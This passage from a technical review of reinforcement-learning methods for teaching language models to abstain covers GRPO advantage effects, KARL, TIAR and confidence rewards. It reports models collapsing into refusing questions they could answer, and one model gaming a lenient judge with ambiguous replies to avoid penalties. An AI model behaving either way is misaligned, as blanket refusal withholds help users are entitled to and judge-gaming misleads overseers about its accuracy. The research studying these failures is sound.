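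A developer could instead set the threshold by keeping abstentions at 0 and scoring wrong answers −L, following the break-even rule. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO can cancel the effect of L. Suppose only one reply in a group of eight attempts an answer. Its advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of L, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. Once the model rarely answers, its effective threshold therefore returns to one half. With L = 9, training then encourages the model to answer a question that it gets right 60 percent of the time, although the developer intended a threshold of 0.9. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this.

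### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite's 100 percent abstention is an extreme case of what *KARL* calls the "abstention trap". The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on everything. Every reply in a group then earned 0, so no reply had an advantage and the model couldn't learn to answer again.

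They traced the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention, and each one trains the model to abstain more. Reducing the reward for abstaining doesn't weaken this effect, because the advantages in such a group stay the same as long as an abstention earns more than a wrong answer.

Che and colleagues show that training on hard questions can make a model refuse easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points overall, and had the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. On 500 held-out questions that the model answered with high accuracy, the median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the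 time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model didn't prevent the collapse, because its effect on the decision to answer, like the reward's, shrinks as the probability of answering approaches zero.

They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapsing into constant abstention because always answering may not be a losing strategy on its training data. The untrained Llama did give more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG when it had documents. But a model doesn't always collapse completely when always answering is a losing strategy. Before training, Qwen answering from memory was wrong far more often than it was right, and after TruthRL it abstained on about two thirds of CRAG questions.

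*KARL* addresses the problem with a new reward that it phases in during training. If at least one of the eight replies to a question is correct, correct replies earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first half of training, half of the questions instead use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so for those questions a group with no correct answer has no effect on training. In the second half, every question uses the new reward.

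The table compares the result with other methods trained on the same dataset, again as correct and wrong percentages:

| Training | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7, 55.3 | 71.6, 27.1 | 23.0, 44.5 | 49.7, 33.3 |
| Fixed labels (R-Tuning) | 24.8, 18.4 | 55.4, 8.7 | 9.3, 3.3 | 35.4, 4.5 |
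| Plain three-way reward | 34.9, 11.5 | 61.4, 6.3 | 11.9, 5.1 | 39.2, 8.6 |
| KARL | 42.7, 16.7 | 67.9, 8.6 | 26.3, 24.2 | 51.7, 17.4 |

For Llama, both kinds of reinforcement learning clearly beat fixed labels. For Qwen, the evidence is weaker. When a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, the plain three-way reward scores about the same as fixed labels, with 6.8 against 6.0 points per hundred on Natural Questions and 30.6 against 30.9 on TriviaQA. KARL scores 34.3 on TriviaQA but only 2.1 on Natural Questions. The paper reports a large gain on Natural Questions, from 26.0 to 51.3, because it uses Xu and colleagues' reliability score, which can reward wrong answers more than abstentions.

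KARL's reward also brings back the lenient rule that a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly once. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, 57 percent of groups of eight attempts will include at least one correct answer. This may be why models trained with KARL answer more questions than models trained with the plain reward. Answering more suits users only if mistakes do little harm.

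The schedule depends on the model continuing to abstain sometimes. When the researchers used the simpler reward for every question in the first half, the model permanently stopped abstaining and ended with 44.5 percent wrong answers on Natural Questions. The choice of training questions also matters. When trained only on questions it already answered correctly about 90 percent of the time, the model abstained on 0.5 percent of the test and was wrong on 51.0 percent. Developers don't need a label for each question, but they still need to know roughly how hard the training set is for their model.

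### Reweighting by the group's own answers

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, a different group from the one behind the Refusal Index, adjust the strength of the signal to the difficulty of the question. They compute the share of attempted answers that are correct,

p̂ = correct / (correct + wrong),

and add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, p̂ is 0 and the abstention's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.73. In the group with four correct and two wrong, p̂ is 0.67 and the advantage falls from −0.30 to −0.63.

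The researchers make the adjustment after computing the advantages in the usual way. Changing the abstention reward itself raised the group's mean reward on hard questions, which weakened the signal from rare correct answers. That version lowered average accuracy from 67.07 to 66.31 percent.

The method is presented as an answer to the plain reward's fixed threshold of one half, but it doesn't move the threshold. The adjustment is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The original advantage already has the same sign in each case, so the adjustment only increases its magnitude. The method also can't help a collapsed model recover, because p̂ is undefined for a group with no attempts.

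TIAR's gains are small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which mostly contains questions that nobody could answer as asked. For Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the plain reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Pan and colleagues claim the best scores in five of six categories, but in their main table TIAR is alone in first place in one category for Llama and two for Qwen. TIAR scored higher than R-Tuning in all six categories with Llama but in only two with Qwen, where R-Tuning scored higher in three and tied in one. Each result comes from a single training run.

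### Grading and sampling during training

Grading errors do more damage here than in a fixed dataset, because the model adapts to them as it trains. In the group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, a string check that rejects two of the correct answers makes wrong answers appear to outnumber correct ones. This changes the advantage of abstaining from −0.30 to +0.30. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with a rule-based check, the trained model answered 3.6 percent of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest.

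*KARL* reports that when a lenient language model judged whether replies were correct, wrong or abstentions, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies. The judge would accept such a reply as correct if it included the answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for mistakes. The method now searches for stock phrases such as "I don't know" first and sends only the remaining replies to the judge. These precautions require reference answers, so the method doesn't help with questions that have none.

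Reinforcement learning also still requires sampling. One pass through KARL's 19,200 training questions takes about 154,000 replies, or eight per question, which is close to the ten used in the labelling procedure. A developer who has stored the labelling answers can change the threshold without sampling again, whereas changing the abstention reward requires another training run. Training itself also takes a lot of compute, with 20 updates of TIAR taking 107 GPU-hours.

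### Leaving abstention out of training

Che and colleagues propose avoiding collapse by never rewarding abstention at all. The model answers every training question and also produces a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

The developer applies a threshold to c only when people use the model, and can change the threshold without retraining. In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a probe supplying the confidence, the share of questions answered rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent.

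The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 20 percent of the time and reports 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, but it could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0. Something like this may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters abstained on 3 percent of mathematics problems before training with the squared-error reward and 99 percent afterward.

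A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component, a selector, to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained the selector on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. As a baseline, they used the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from the baseline's 20.2 percent to 30.9 percent on average, and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

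The tested changes to the reinforcement learning reward and training schedule brought no consistent gain. Those runs used only 504 questions, so they don't rule out better results with more training. On Natural Questions, the selector scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.
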